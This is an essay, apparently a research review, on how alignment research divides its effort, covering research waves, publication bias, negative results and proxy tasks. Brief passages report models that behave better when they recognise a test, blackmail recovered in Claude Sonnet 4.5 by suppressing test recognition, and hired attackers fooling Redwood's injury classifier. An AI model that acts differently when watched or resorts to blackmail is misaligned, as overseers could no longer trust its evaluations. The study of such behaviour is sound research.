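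Structures of important proteins might be lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aim to cover a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. The link between importance and low quality was weaker in those groups, which suggests that racing was at least partly responsible.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but an improved structure took 3.1 years on average to appear and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The low figure counts only the 18,963 repeats that met the strictest definition of an improvement, at $80,000 each. The high figure counts all 54,816 repeated structures at $160,000 each, and some of those repeats may have had nothing to do with racing.

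A survey experiment suggests that the pressure exists elsewhere too. Hill and Stein asked researchers to imagine a project and randomly varied how likely a rival was. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that one was unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields, which did not include computer science, researchers in every field planned to finish sooner when a rival was likely.

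Rushed work may take less work to repair in alignment. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a 1960 survey of bird proteins that a later scientist could have extended to more species without redoing the earlier ones. An interpretability study with public code and models is more like the bird survey, because another team can add a missing baseline and rerun the experiment. Human debate experiments are more like protein structures, because repairing a poorly designed one may need new participants and months of work.

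### Do alignment researchers overlap too little?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical alignment research, raised almost the opposite concern in 2023. He argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many highly skilled people does not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people with the vision to lead research each pursue a new direction. He saw no synergy, for example, between the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and that of Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known researchers. He thought good support might double one leader's speed, but he had tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction.

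Soares illustrated the problem with a deliberately crude model in which every direction would succeed after 30 years of study, so ten leaders pursuing separate directions would need as long as one. A commenter replied that the time is more likely to be random. If each direction takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the first of n directions succeeds after 30/n years on average, the same as if the researchers had worked together on one direction. Another commenter noted that Soares's concern still applies if every direction needs some minimum time. With a minimum of 10 years and a random wait averaging another 20, one leader would need 30 years on average, four would need 15, and forty would still need 10.5.

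Others questioned whether the description fits the whole field. Several groups were already working on similar problems in interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). One commenter thought even failed projects help newcomers by showing which directions others have explored. Another blamed repeated work on the culture of alignment forums, where people enjoy reinventing ideas and get credit for it, while academic reviewers make authors build on earlier work. If that is right, researchers may repeat old work without saving time or testing an earlier result.

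Soares and his critics relied on experience and simple models, and none of them measured how much faster larger groups work. The SAE wave shows that many alignment researchers can work on one method and use each other's tools, but not how much time this saved. It also doesn't refute Soares, because he was talking about people who set new directions, and most people in a wave join a direction that someone else has set. The field could have too little overlap among people who set directions and too much among people who join them.

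## Do popular topics draw effort away from neglected ones?

When many researchers join a direction that someone else has set, fewer may be left to work on anything else. How much this matters depends on how much one more researcher would add to the popular work compared with the neglected work. The first researcher on a neglected method may add far more than the hundredth on a popular one.

### Why a field should divide its effort

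Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed how scientists who each make a sensible choice can divide their work badly. He imagines chemists with two methods for finding a molecule's structure, one of which they all consider more promising. If they all choose that method and only the other works, they never find the structure. His real examples include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did.

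Zollman's network models describe how scientists learn which option is better. Kitcher assumes that they already know, and asks how many people should work on each. Suppose that 100 researchers can choose between a stronger and a weaker method. If n of them work on the stronger method and m on the weaker one, the chances of success are

stronger method: 0.5(1 − e^(−n/20))

weaker method: 0.2(1 − e^(−m/20))

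However many people join, the stronger method never has more than a 50% chance of success and the weaker one never more than 20%. Each extra person also adds less than the one before. The first 20 people on the stronger method give it a 32% chance, the next 20 add 12 percentage points, and the last 20 of 100 add only 0.6. By Kitcher's formula, the best number for the stronger method is

n = 100/2 + 10 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 59

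which leaves 41 for the weaker one. This split gives 0.65 expected successes, compared with 0.50 if everyone works on the stronger method. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so 0.65 is also the probability of finding the answer. If they could both succeed, independently of each other, and a second success were worth nothing, the best split would be 64 to 36. The probability of at least one success would then be 57%, so dividing the work would still help, but by less.

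The best division of people between methods also depends on the size of the field. With the same two methods, a field of 20 people should put 19 on the stronger method and one on the weaker, while a field of 1,000 should divide almost equally. A small field therefore has good reason to concentrate, and the argument for spreading out gets stronger as the field grows.

### Does competition for credit help?

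Kitcher thought that ambition could partly replace a central planner. If everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, and all 100 people use the stronger method, each has about a 0.5% chance of winning. Someone who switched to the weaker method alone would have a 0.98% chance, so people have a selfish reason to switch. They stop gaining from switching when 79 people are on the stronger method and 21 on the weaker one. That split raises expected successes to 0.62, which achieves most of the possible improvement but still leaves too many people on the stronger method.

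This works only if one person can make progress alone. Suppose instead that each method needs 40 people to reach its full chance of success and advances slowly until many of them have joined. Someone who switched alone would have about a 0.04% chance of the prize, so nobody would switch, even though dividing the field could raise expected successes from 0.5 to 0.7. By Kitcher's formula for such cases, more than 20 people would have to switch together before any of them gained. He concludes that laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once can be useful.

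In science, most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, a custom known as the priority rule. Michael Strevens, another philosopher, defends it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way to allocate researchers efficiently. Romero explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) that this argument assumes the first discovery brings great benefits and a second one brings none. Scientists who get credit only for coming first have an extra reason to choose the method most likely to succeed. In the example, the best split does shift toward the stronger method when a second success is worthless, from 59–41 to 64–36. But sharing the prize equally already puts 79 people on that method, so an extra incentive to choose it would make the division worse.

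Strevens examined how the rule can fail in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). If all goes well, competition for credit steers people away from fashionable ideas that already have too many researchers. But several things can cause herding, in which one research programme ends up with far more people than it should have. Funders can counteract this. Strevens mentions that the US National Science Foundation pays for initiatives to attract scientists to neglected areas, but he considers its influence tiny compared with that of an imaginary planner who could assign every scientist to a programme.

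The theory also has weak points that matter for alignment. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, points out that everyone in these models has to know what everyone else is working on. AI companies keep some of their research private. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, doubt that the priority rule works as Strevens describes, because of how news of discoveries spreads through a community.

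Romero objects that scientists get credit for being first whether or not their finding is correct. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and confirmed only 11% of them, yet other scientists had cited the unconfirmed papers about as often as the confirmed ones. The neglected work may therefore include checking popular results as well as research on unpopular methods.

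### What alignment researchers publish on

Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers is the best evidence of how alignment researchers divide their effort. Agent foundations, the theoretical branch, made up a smaller share of papers over time, but the number of papers on it did not fall. Interpretability's share also shrank, even though its number of papers grew enormously. The paper counts for each topic below are calculated from the published shares.

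| Topic | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 papers (55.9%) | 417 papers (32.5%) | 22-fold |
| Attacking or constraining models | 6 papers (18%) | about 770 papers (60%) | about 130-fold |
| Agent foundations | 6 papers (17.6%) | 8 papers (0.6%) | 1.3-fold |
| All safety papers | 34 papers | 1,282 papers | 38-fold |

The number of people working on agent foundations has stayed steady, while almost all of the alignment field's growth has gone to other areas. Popular topics therefore do not seem to have shrunk agent foundations, though some people may have left for those topics and been replaced by newcomers. Finding out would require following individual researchers from year to year.

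Silva and Oduro collected main-programme papers from four general machine-learning conferences, three on language processing and three on ethics. They used language models to screen titles and abstracts, keeping only papers in which safety was at least as important as the other aims. The sample excluded workshop papers, journal articles, preprints and company reports, so topics covered mainly in those will look more neglected than they are. This may partly explain why the sample contains only 14 papers in six years on scheming and deception, and only two on control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm.

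The smallest numbers are the least reliable. In 2020 a single paper made up almost 3% of the total. When Silva and Oduro repeated the sorting with another language model, 85% of papers got the same broad topic. If just 1% of the 2025 safety papers belonged in agent foundations but were sorted elsewhere, that would be 13 papers, more than the eight the sorting found. The fall in share is much too large to be a sorting error, but the rise from six papers to eight is too small to mean much.

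Paper counts are a poor measure of labour because one paper may take a month and another two years. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's yearly catalogue of alignment research, estimates staff directly. It puts the agenda, which applies simple interpretability tools to practical safety problems, at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. Staff could double without leaving that range, and a single year's estimate does not show where the people came from. Counting the ten people named in the entry would be no better, because they include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who both have plenty of other work.

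### The argument that researchers choose easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field has divided its effort very badly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most of his colleagues to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, they work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of the ones that decide whether humanity survives.

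His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imagined newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate and has modest but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

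This process can shift a field toward easy problems even if nobody prefers them at the start. Suppose that 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and that each year 60% of the first group and 20% of the second give up. After two years, eight people are still working on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one, so the easy problem's share of the remaining people has risen from 50% to 80%.

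Wentworth adds two causes. He suggests that AI companies favour theories of alignment that let them keep building more powerful systems. He also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. In his account, a researcher briefly considers the core difficulty, sees no way to start, turns to something easier, and then finds a justification for it.

The selection argument is plausible, and Wentworth accepts that under it the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. But he assumes that they mostly are not, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The flinching explanation is hard to test because he predicts that anyone who loses one justification will find another, so a researcher's good reasons for choosing a topic could never count against the explanation. Debate is also an awkward example of an easy problem, given its early failures, though even a negative result is something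 to show a funder.

The wave of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fits part of Wentworth's account, because much of the effort in 2024 went into improving an easily measured score. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind later suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they and Wentworth draw opposite lessons about where the effort should go. The DeepMind team moved towards practical problems with quick feedback, which is roughly what Wentworth criticizes as looking under the streetlight.

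### Would the same people have worked on neglected topics?

Kitcher's model has a fixed number of researchers, so every person who joins one method is unavailable to the other. In a growing field, a popular topic may attract people who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. Someone who took up interpretability out of an interest in language models might otherwise have become a software engineer, in which case their choice took no one away from agent foundations.

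Wentworth's own diagnosis supports this objection. He blames the field's state largely on recruitment through university clubs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In his experience, undergraduates recruited this way rarely know enough to make progress on the hardest problems. He thinks that takes roughly the ability of someone with a physics doctorate. If he is right, most newcomers to popular topics could not have contributed much to the neglected ones. He would recruit physicists instead and have them form a mostly separate community.

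Still, a wave can do harm even if it draws very few people away from a neglected topic. In the earlier example, suppose that 95 people work on the stronger method and five on the weaker one. Fifty newcomers to the stronger method would raise the overall chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. If one of the five left to join them, the chance would fall by 0.8 points, so the field would be worse off despite having 50 more members. Early in the wave, with only 20 people using the stronger method, 50 newcomers would add 17 points, far more than the field would lose if one person left the weaker method. A wave is therefore most likely to waste effort late, when people are still joining a method that already has plenty of researchers.

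Popular topics do less harm to neglected ones if people can take their skills with them when they leave. At least five people who co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had worked on the main tests of SAEs, and they could apply what they had learned to other interpretability methods. Moving to mathematical theory would have been much harder, and Kitcher mentions retraining as one obstacle to a sensible distribution of scientists between fields. The SAE wave may therefore have prepared people for neighbouring topics without making distant ones easier to staff.

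Some topics may also have few researchers because the work was not producing results. Alice's decision to leave was reasonable, given what she had learned. Agent foundations did not shrink in Silva and Oduro's sample, but newcomers may have avoided it because they expected to achieve little there. The low number of papers cannot show whether they were right.

Poor prospects alone don't justify everyone avoiding a topic. Kitcher's formula implies that 100 researchers should all ignore the weaker of two methods only if it is about 150 times less promising than the other. However, the formula assumes that the first few people to work on a method achieve the most. If a topic needs a large group or rare abilities before anyone makes progress, adding a few ordinary researchers may achieve nothing.

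### Does using AI narrow the range of topics?

AI tools could change how researchers divide their effort by making some topics much easier to work on than others. In the largest study of this, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and found 310,957. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

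To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than papers that did not. The difference held in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI use was most common on topics with plenty of data, and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. This resembles Wentworth's streetlight, though here researchers are drawn to available data rather than to easy problems.

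The study compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, so it does not show that scientists narrowed their interests after adopting AI. It also does not show that science now covers fewer topics in total. If researchers publish three times as many papers, their combined work may cover more topics even though a sample of a given size covers slightly fewer. Other scientists also still work without AI, and only 0.75% of the papers in the study used it.

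The finding transfers poorly to alignment for other reasons too. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics, the two subjects closest to alignment research. Most of their data also come from the years before large language models, when scientists mainly used AI to analyse data. Today's agents can also write code and help with proofs. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the most recent papers but call that result preliminary.

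A similar mechanism could still operate in alignment. Coding agents may help most where a researcher can give them an open model, a dataset and a clear score, as in much of interpretability and red-teaming, and less with problems that nobody has stated precisely. Researchers who ask AI models for ideas could also get similar suggestions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, a review by Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which leading models from four companies tended to make the same errors in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. The review also cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who used language models produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Measures of novelty have not shown a comparable rise.

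Recent figures from mathematics give some reason to expect the opposite. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found that mathematics listings on a large preprint site rose by 33.5% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The number of papers grew in 29 of 30 subfields, not just in a few fashionable ones. Nee and colleagues think AI probably contributed, although their method shows only that mathematics grew unusually fast. If AI makes proofs easier to produce and check, agent foundations could also benefit, since much of it is mathematical. Silva and Oduro's method could provide a first test in alignment if someone also recorded which papers had used AI and compared the topics they covered.

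## Do waves end in published negative results or in silence?

Paper counts show when researchers leave a topic, but not why. Anyone who wants to revive a dropped method needs to know what earlier teams tried and how it went wrong. How much they can find out depends on whether those teams published their negative results.

### Four endings

A project can end in four ways. To classify one, go down this list and stop at the first description that fits:

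1. Published negative result: the researchers said publicly that the work had fallen short, and published the test results behind that judgement.
2. Public retreat: they said that it had fallen short or that they were giving up, but published too little data for others to check.
3. Absorption: they announced no failure, and people still use the method in ordinary research or in a product.
4. Silence: they announced nothing, and the work stopped.

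The rule applies to one team's project at a time, because a whole field rarely drops a method at once. Here it is applied to five past efforts:

| Effort | Ended | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's push on sparse autoencoders | March 2025 | Published negative result |
| Redwood Research's injury classifier | 2022 | Published negative result |
| Barnes and Christiano's tests of debate between people | 2020 | Public retreat |
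| MIRI's 2017 research directions | December 2020 | Public retreat |
| Ought's experiments on factored cognition | End of 2019 | Absorption |

None of the five waves ended in silence, but they are easy to find because people wrote about them. A sample this small and selective can't show how often waves end in each way.

### What later readers could learn

DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders gave the task, the baseline and the scores, so other researchers could check its conclusion and dispute it. The case of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is less clear-cut. Redwood wanted a system that would never continue a story by describing an injury. It trained a classifier to filter a language model's suggested continuations, and hired people to find passages that fooled the classifier, to use as further training data. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reported that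 the team could make the filter very strict without much loss of quality in the continuations.

The team later published a less favourable account. Descriptions of injuries still got past the classifier when the researchers sampled text at random, and training on the hired attackers' examples had not reduced the rate. Using the team's attack tools, one researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The team also said its first announcement had been too positive and added a note to it.

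The classifier failed, but the researchers said this doesn't show that adversarial training fails, because their own choices could explain the result. The attackers had mostly found borderline cases, so the classifier saw few blatant ones in training. The team had also retrained it only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tools. Anyone who repeats the project can try to fix these problems. When a reader asked why the team didn't fix them and carry on, a team member replied that it would mean starting almost from scratch, and that simpler tasks would teach them more quickly.

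When researchers retreat from an approach, their explanation of why it failed can be useful even without much data. Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments clearly enough that theorists could propose new debate rules to address it five years later.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained much less about its retreat. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning, and it kept most of this work private. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed", meaning that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

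Those three causes call for different responses. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, someone else should try again, but a flaw in the theory would be a reason not to. Outsiders can't tell which applies without knowing what MIRI tried. They learned only that two well-informed people had lost hope, partly because progress was slow and MIRI believed the field had a deadline. Some of MIRI's staff still hoped to rescue the work. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 on all its activities, so the few paragraphs about this project may represent a lot of work.

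Ought, a nonprofit, studied factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that different people or AI systems can handle without seeing the whole. In one experiment, participants judged arguments one step at a time. Ought found that this exposed some false claims, but participants disagreed so often about which steps were valid that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. In 2023 it turned Elicit into a separate company and transferred most of its staff there (Ought, 2023).

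This is the least clear of the five cases, because Ought had published mixed results before it moved on. It saw Elicit as a continuation of the same approach, in which people approve each step of the reasoning. But researchers may find Elicit helpful even if splitting up arguments is a poor way to supervise AI systems, so a successful product wouldn't answer the research question. Some of the research interest also passed to other people. When a forum user asked whether anyone outside Elicit was still studying factored cognition, stuhlmueller named Samuel Bowman, who went on to work on the human debate experiments (*All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*).

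Projects that end in silence leave the smallest record, and outsiders may hear of them only by accident. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but "resulted in (essentially) nothing". This push may have been the last stage of the 2017 work or a separate project. If it was separate, the employee's remark is a poor substitute for a report on what went wrong.

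### Why failures go unreported

A negative result usually earns little credit. The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites people to repeat published work, say the field mainly rewards novelty, but a study that checks an earlier claim offers no new design, dataset or record score. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar complaint about refutations.

A convincing negative result also takes a lot of work, because researchers must first rule out bugs, bad settings and unsuitable tasks. Redwood's researchers would have had to redo most of their project to show that adversarial training itself was at fault. They had already lost confidence in their setup, and spending months proving this would have kept them from making progress.

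Researchers may also worry that a failure will reflect badly on them. Suppose that half of all researchers are skilled, and that a skilled researcher gets a sound method to work 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%. If people think the method has a 30% chance of being sound, a reported failure lowers the chance that the researcher is skilled from 50% to 45%. If they think it has a 90% chance, the same failure lowers the researcher's chance of being skilled to 25%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that admitting failure hurts a researcher's reputation most at the height of a wave, when nearly everyone expects the method to work and other people have the most to gain from hearing about the failure.

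The worry may be exaggerated. Several readers thanked Redwood's team for its second account, and one wrote that it made him hopeful about the field's ability to correct itself. But Redwood was already well known, and a student with one failed project might not be received as warmly.

### Publication bias in other sciences

Other sciences have measured how many results go unpublished. In the social sciences, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) found that null results were 40 percentage points less likely to be published than strong ones, and 60 points less likely to be written up. Much of the loss therefore happened before any journal could reject a paper, because researchers had decided that writing one was not worth the trouble.

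*Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) cites that study and a starker example from medicine. Turner and colleagues (2008) looked at antidepressant trials that the US drug regulator had used in its decisions. A doctor who relied on journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, but the figure fell to 51% when the unpublished trials were included.

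Both studies relied on a list of research that people had started, published or not. Alignment has no such list, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure. The incentives are similar, but informal posts are a normal way to publish in alignment, and a researcher can write one about a failed project in a day or two. The bias could therefore be smaller than in medicine. It could also be larger, because no regulator requires alignment teams to report anything.

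### When private failures mislead rivals

In *Information disclosure in preemption races* (2025), Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti show that when researchers are racing each other, disclosing more of their failures may help less than expected and can do harm.

In their model, several rivals separately study the same project, which is either good or bad. If it is bad, each rival will find a fatal flaw after a random time and quit. The first to commit to the project, for example by publishing, pays a cost and, if the project is good, gets the whole reward.

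Suppose two rival researchers, Ana and Ben, each start with a 50% chance that an idea is good. If the idea is bad, each had a 60% chance of finding a flaw by now. Ana has found none, so on her own evidence the chance that the idea is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. If Ben always announces the flaws he finds and has announced none, the chance rises to 86%.

Now suppose that Ben keeps his failures private, and that both planned to publish today unless they had found a flaw. If the idea is good, both try to publish, and each has an even chance of being first. If it is bad, there is a 60% chance that Ben has already quit, in which case Ana is certain to be first. Otherwise she again has an even chance, so her total chance of being first with a bad idea is 0.6 + 0.4/2, or 80%. If she does come first, the chance that the idea is good is only

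(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 61%.

Publishing before Ben is a bad sign, because he may have held back after finding something wrong. Economists call this the winner's curse. Researchers who understand it wait longer and look for more evidence before they publish.

Disclosure removes the curse and lets rivals learn from each other, but it also makes them publish sooner. If two rivals disclose every failure, the earliest date at which either would publish arrives in half the time it would take if they disclosed none. When the rivals are alike and the winner takes everything, these effects cancel out. Competition pushes both researchers to publish as soon as the expected reward covers the cost. If the cost is 70% of the reward, they publish once they are 70% sure, whether their evidence comes from two people's work or from one person's longer work. Out of 100 ideas, 50 of them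 good, they would eventually publish all the good ones and about 21 of the bad ones, whether or not they disclose failures.

If other people lose more from a bad idea than the researchers do, they may prefer failures to stay private, because researchers then commit to an idea later. In alignment, for example, the users of an AI system could suffer if its developer relied on a safety method that did not work.

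The result changes when one rival discloses more than the other. The more secretive rival learns faster and can wait, because the less informed one isn't yet confident enough to publish. Together they do best when one discloses everything and the other nothing. Raising both rivals' disclosure equally can help up to a point and then do harm, and that point comes sooner when competition is fierce. A moderate reward for disclosure works better than a large one, which would lead both to disclose everything and start racing again.

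Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policy should first make the race less winner-take-all, and promote transparency only once competition is milder. If a single planner decided when researchers publish, more disclosure would always help, so any harm from disclosure comes from the race between researchers.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to alignment. Scientists who come second often still get a fair share of the credit. Bobtcheff and colleagues themselves cite Hill and Stein's finding that scooped papers lose only about a fifth of their citations. If alignment is similar, competition may already be mild enough for more disclosure to be worthwhile. The model also assumes that studying the project takes no resources, so disclosure never saves anyone any work. In a research wave, saving others work is a large part of a negative result's value.

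There is some evidence that people respond to news of a rival's failure. Bobtcheff and colleagues describe Krieger's 2021 study of drug companies, which have to report the results of their trials. A company became more likely to drop a project after seeing a rival drop a drug that used similar technology, even though it then had one fewer competitor.

### Informal progress updates

One remedy is to make failures easier to report. Anthropic's interpretability team began publishing monthly updates on unfinished work, and Google DeepMind's team copied the idea with an update that collected short notes below its standard for a paper, including small investigations, replications and negative results.

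One note concerned latents that never activate, a common problem in training sparse autoencoders. Anthropic had suggested a new way to revive them in a January update, but DeepMind's team found that it did worse than the existing remedy, resampling. A small change made the new method competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tested several suggestions from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one. Few people would write a paper about any of this, but each note could save another team several days.

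The low standard of proof is also the main weakness of these notes. DeepMind's researchers expected some of their notes to be wrong, and asked people to treat them like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting. A reader who drops a method because of such a note may be relying on a very shallow trial. Such notes are better for making small technical choices than for judging whole research directions.

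### A track for reproducibility at NeurIPS

Another remedy is to give more credit for checking published results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as a small experiment at the ICLR conference, and university courses later built their teaching around it. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS, its first at a major machine-learning conference. The organisers say they value a careful study that fails to reproduce a result as much as one that confirms it.

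NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies of claims published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals since 2025. It also welcomes tools for checking papers and reviews of how well results reproduce across a whole research area. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept the study. The NeurIPS track's committee then checks only that it fits the track's scope.

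The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge accepted 16 papers, which their authors are due to present in Sydney on 10 December 2026. It gave its best-paper award to Iversen and colleagues' AI audit of 100 NeurIPS papers. One of the two outstanding-paper awards went to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, in which Schaeffer and two colleagues criticise claims about a popular way of choosing a language model's next word. The other went to a study of interpretability in a simplified type of network.

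At least four of the 16 papers are about interpretability, including one on sparse autoencoders for an image model. Two teams examined the same paper on simplified networks, and two others examined the same method for making recommendations fairer. This overlap can be useful if the teams work independently, but the two fairness studies share a co-author.

Sixteen papers are very few for a conference that received more than 20,000 submissions the year before. The track also can't do much about silence, because it covers only published claims and a project can fail before anyone publishes one. MIRI's private research would not have qualified, nor would a method that dozens of people tried for two weeks and dropped. Many alignment results first appear on forums and company websites, and these don't qualify either unless a conference or journal later accepts them.

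Other organisers have offered prizes. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) set aside $500 of its $4,000 in computing credits for the best refutation or negative result. Participants had to publish a log of their experiments, including simplifications and failures, and those who wanted the $500 also had to publish a full record of what their AI agent did. Abid counted 6,816 logs, about three for each paper examined. Many results were inconclusive because code or data was missing or the tests were too small, but the logs remain public, so other researchers can see what participants tried.

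Researchers in medicine and economics go further and record studies before anyone knows the results. Leading medical journals accept only trials that researchers have registered in advance, so others can see which trials' results were never reported. The *Journal of Development Economics* lets researchers submit a planned study and can accept it before they collect the data, so a null result cannot count against them. Alignment researchers could do the same for large planned experiments, such as a trial of debate with human judges. This would be harder for exploratory work, where the plan may change every few days.

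## Can a wave settle anything when researchers disagree about what success is?

Researchers who register a study in advance have to say what result would count as success. Interpretability researchers often disagree about that because they have different goals. Some want to find the concepts a model actually uses and learn how it computes with them. Others want help with practical tasks, such as catching a model that deceives its users. An experiment can be a clear failure for the second group but almost irrelevant to the first.

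In DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on harmful prompts, for example, SAE probes did worse than linear probes. That nearly settles the question for someone who needs a detector, but as Sam Marks argued, it settles little for someone who wants to know whether an SAE's latents match the model's own concepts.

Researchers with different goals can also disagree about how much a success achieved. Anthropic brought back misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a pattern associated with recognising tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The method helped with a real audit before release, but anyone who wants a full account of how the model reasons would learn little from it.

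| Result | If the aim is to find a model's concepts | If the aim is to help with tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes beat SAE probes on harmful prompts | Weak evidence | Failure |
| Subtracting one pattern brings back misaligned behaviour | Little progress | Success |
| New SAE designs reconstruct activations more accurately | Perhaps progress | No progress until someone finds a use |

Researchers with different aims can still agree on what happened in each row. So a wave can settle whether one method beats another on a stated task, but not whether SAEs "failed", because that also depends on a judgement about what SAEs were for.

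### Six months of better scores

DeepMind's interpretability team took up SAEs hoping they would make any set of activations readable to people. In December 2025 the team wrote that it had learned little about whether they could do this in the first six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said much the same about the first half of 2024 in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The two periods only partly overlap, so these are rough recollections, but both Nanda and the team blame the way the team measured progress.

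The team had tracked reconstruction and sparsity, and researchers found designs that improved the trade-off between them. They also learned that they could train SAEs on the largest models without problems. But nobody knew what a better score meant. Suppose a new design cuts the share of the variation that the SAE fails to reconstruct from 20% to 15%. The remaining 15% might be unimportant, or it might include everything the model represents about deception. The team noticed that larger SAEs found new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, so at least some of the missing part mattered.

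The team now thinks it would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on tasks. This is a judgment in hindsight, and no comparable team spent the same months doing so. The timing is consistent with it, though, because the clearest answers about SAEs came after researchers began comparing them with simpler methods on tasks.

### Testing on a proxy task

The team's remedy is to give each project a long-term goal and a proxy task that tracks progress towards it. Researchers check a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

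Researchers working on test recognition want to stop future models from behaving differently when tested. As a proxy, they take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to suppress the effect.

The task gave a clear comparison between methods, and SAEs did no better than subtracting the pattern from one pair of prompts. The team says that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. The task showed that this prediction was wrong, which reconstruction scores could not have done.

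### Three objections to proxy tasks

Researchers may improve the score without getting closer to the goal. In Anthropic's work, subtracting several patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring back misaligned behaviour such as blackmail. A careless team might keep trying patterns until the model misbehaved. Suppose that subtracting an irrelevant pattern has a 10% chance of causing misbehaviour as a side effect. If the team tries 20 of them, there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear to work. Researchers should therefore choose a pattern by how well it suppresses test recognition, and accept whatever rate of misbehaviour results.

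Even then, the pattern might include something related to misalignment, so that subtracting the pattern makes a well-behaved model misbehave. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lists it as something to check. More generally, the team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could mislead them and to replace it when it no longer tracks the goal.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) doubt that choosing good tasks is enough. They think success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would fail at the real goal. They think SAE probes did badly on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which concepts should carry over. They want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result should generalise, so that others can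 check them before relying on the method. This is more demanding than trying a method on new data, but it could warn of failures that the new data miss.

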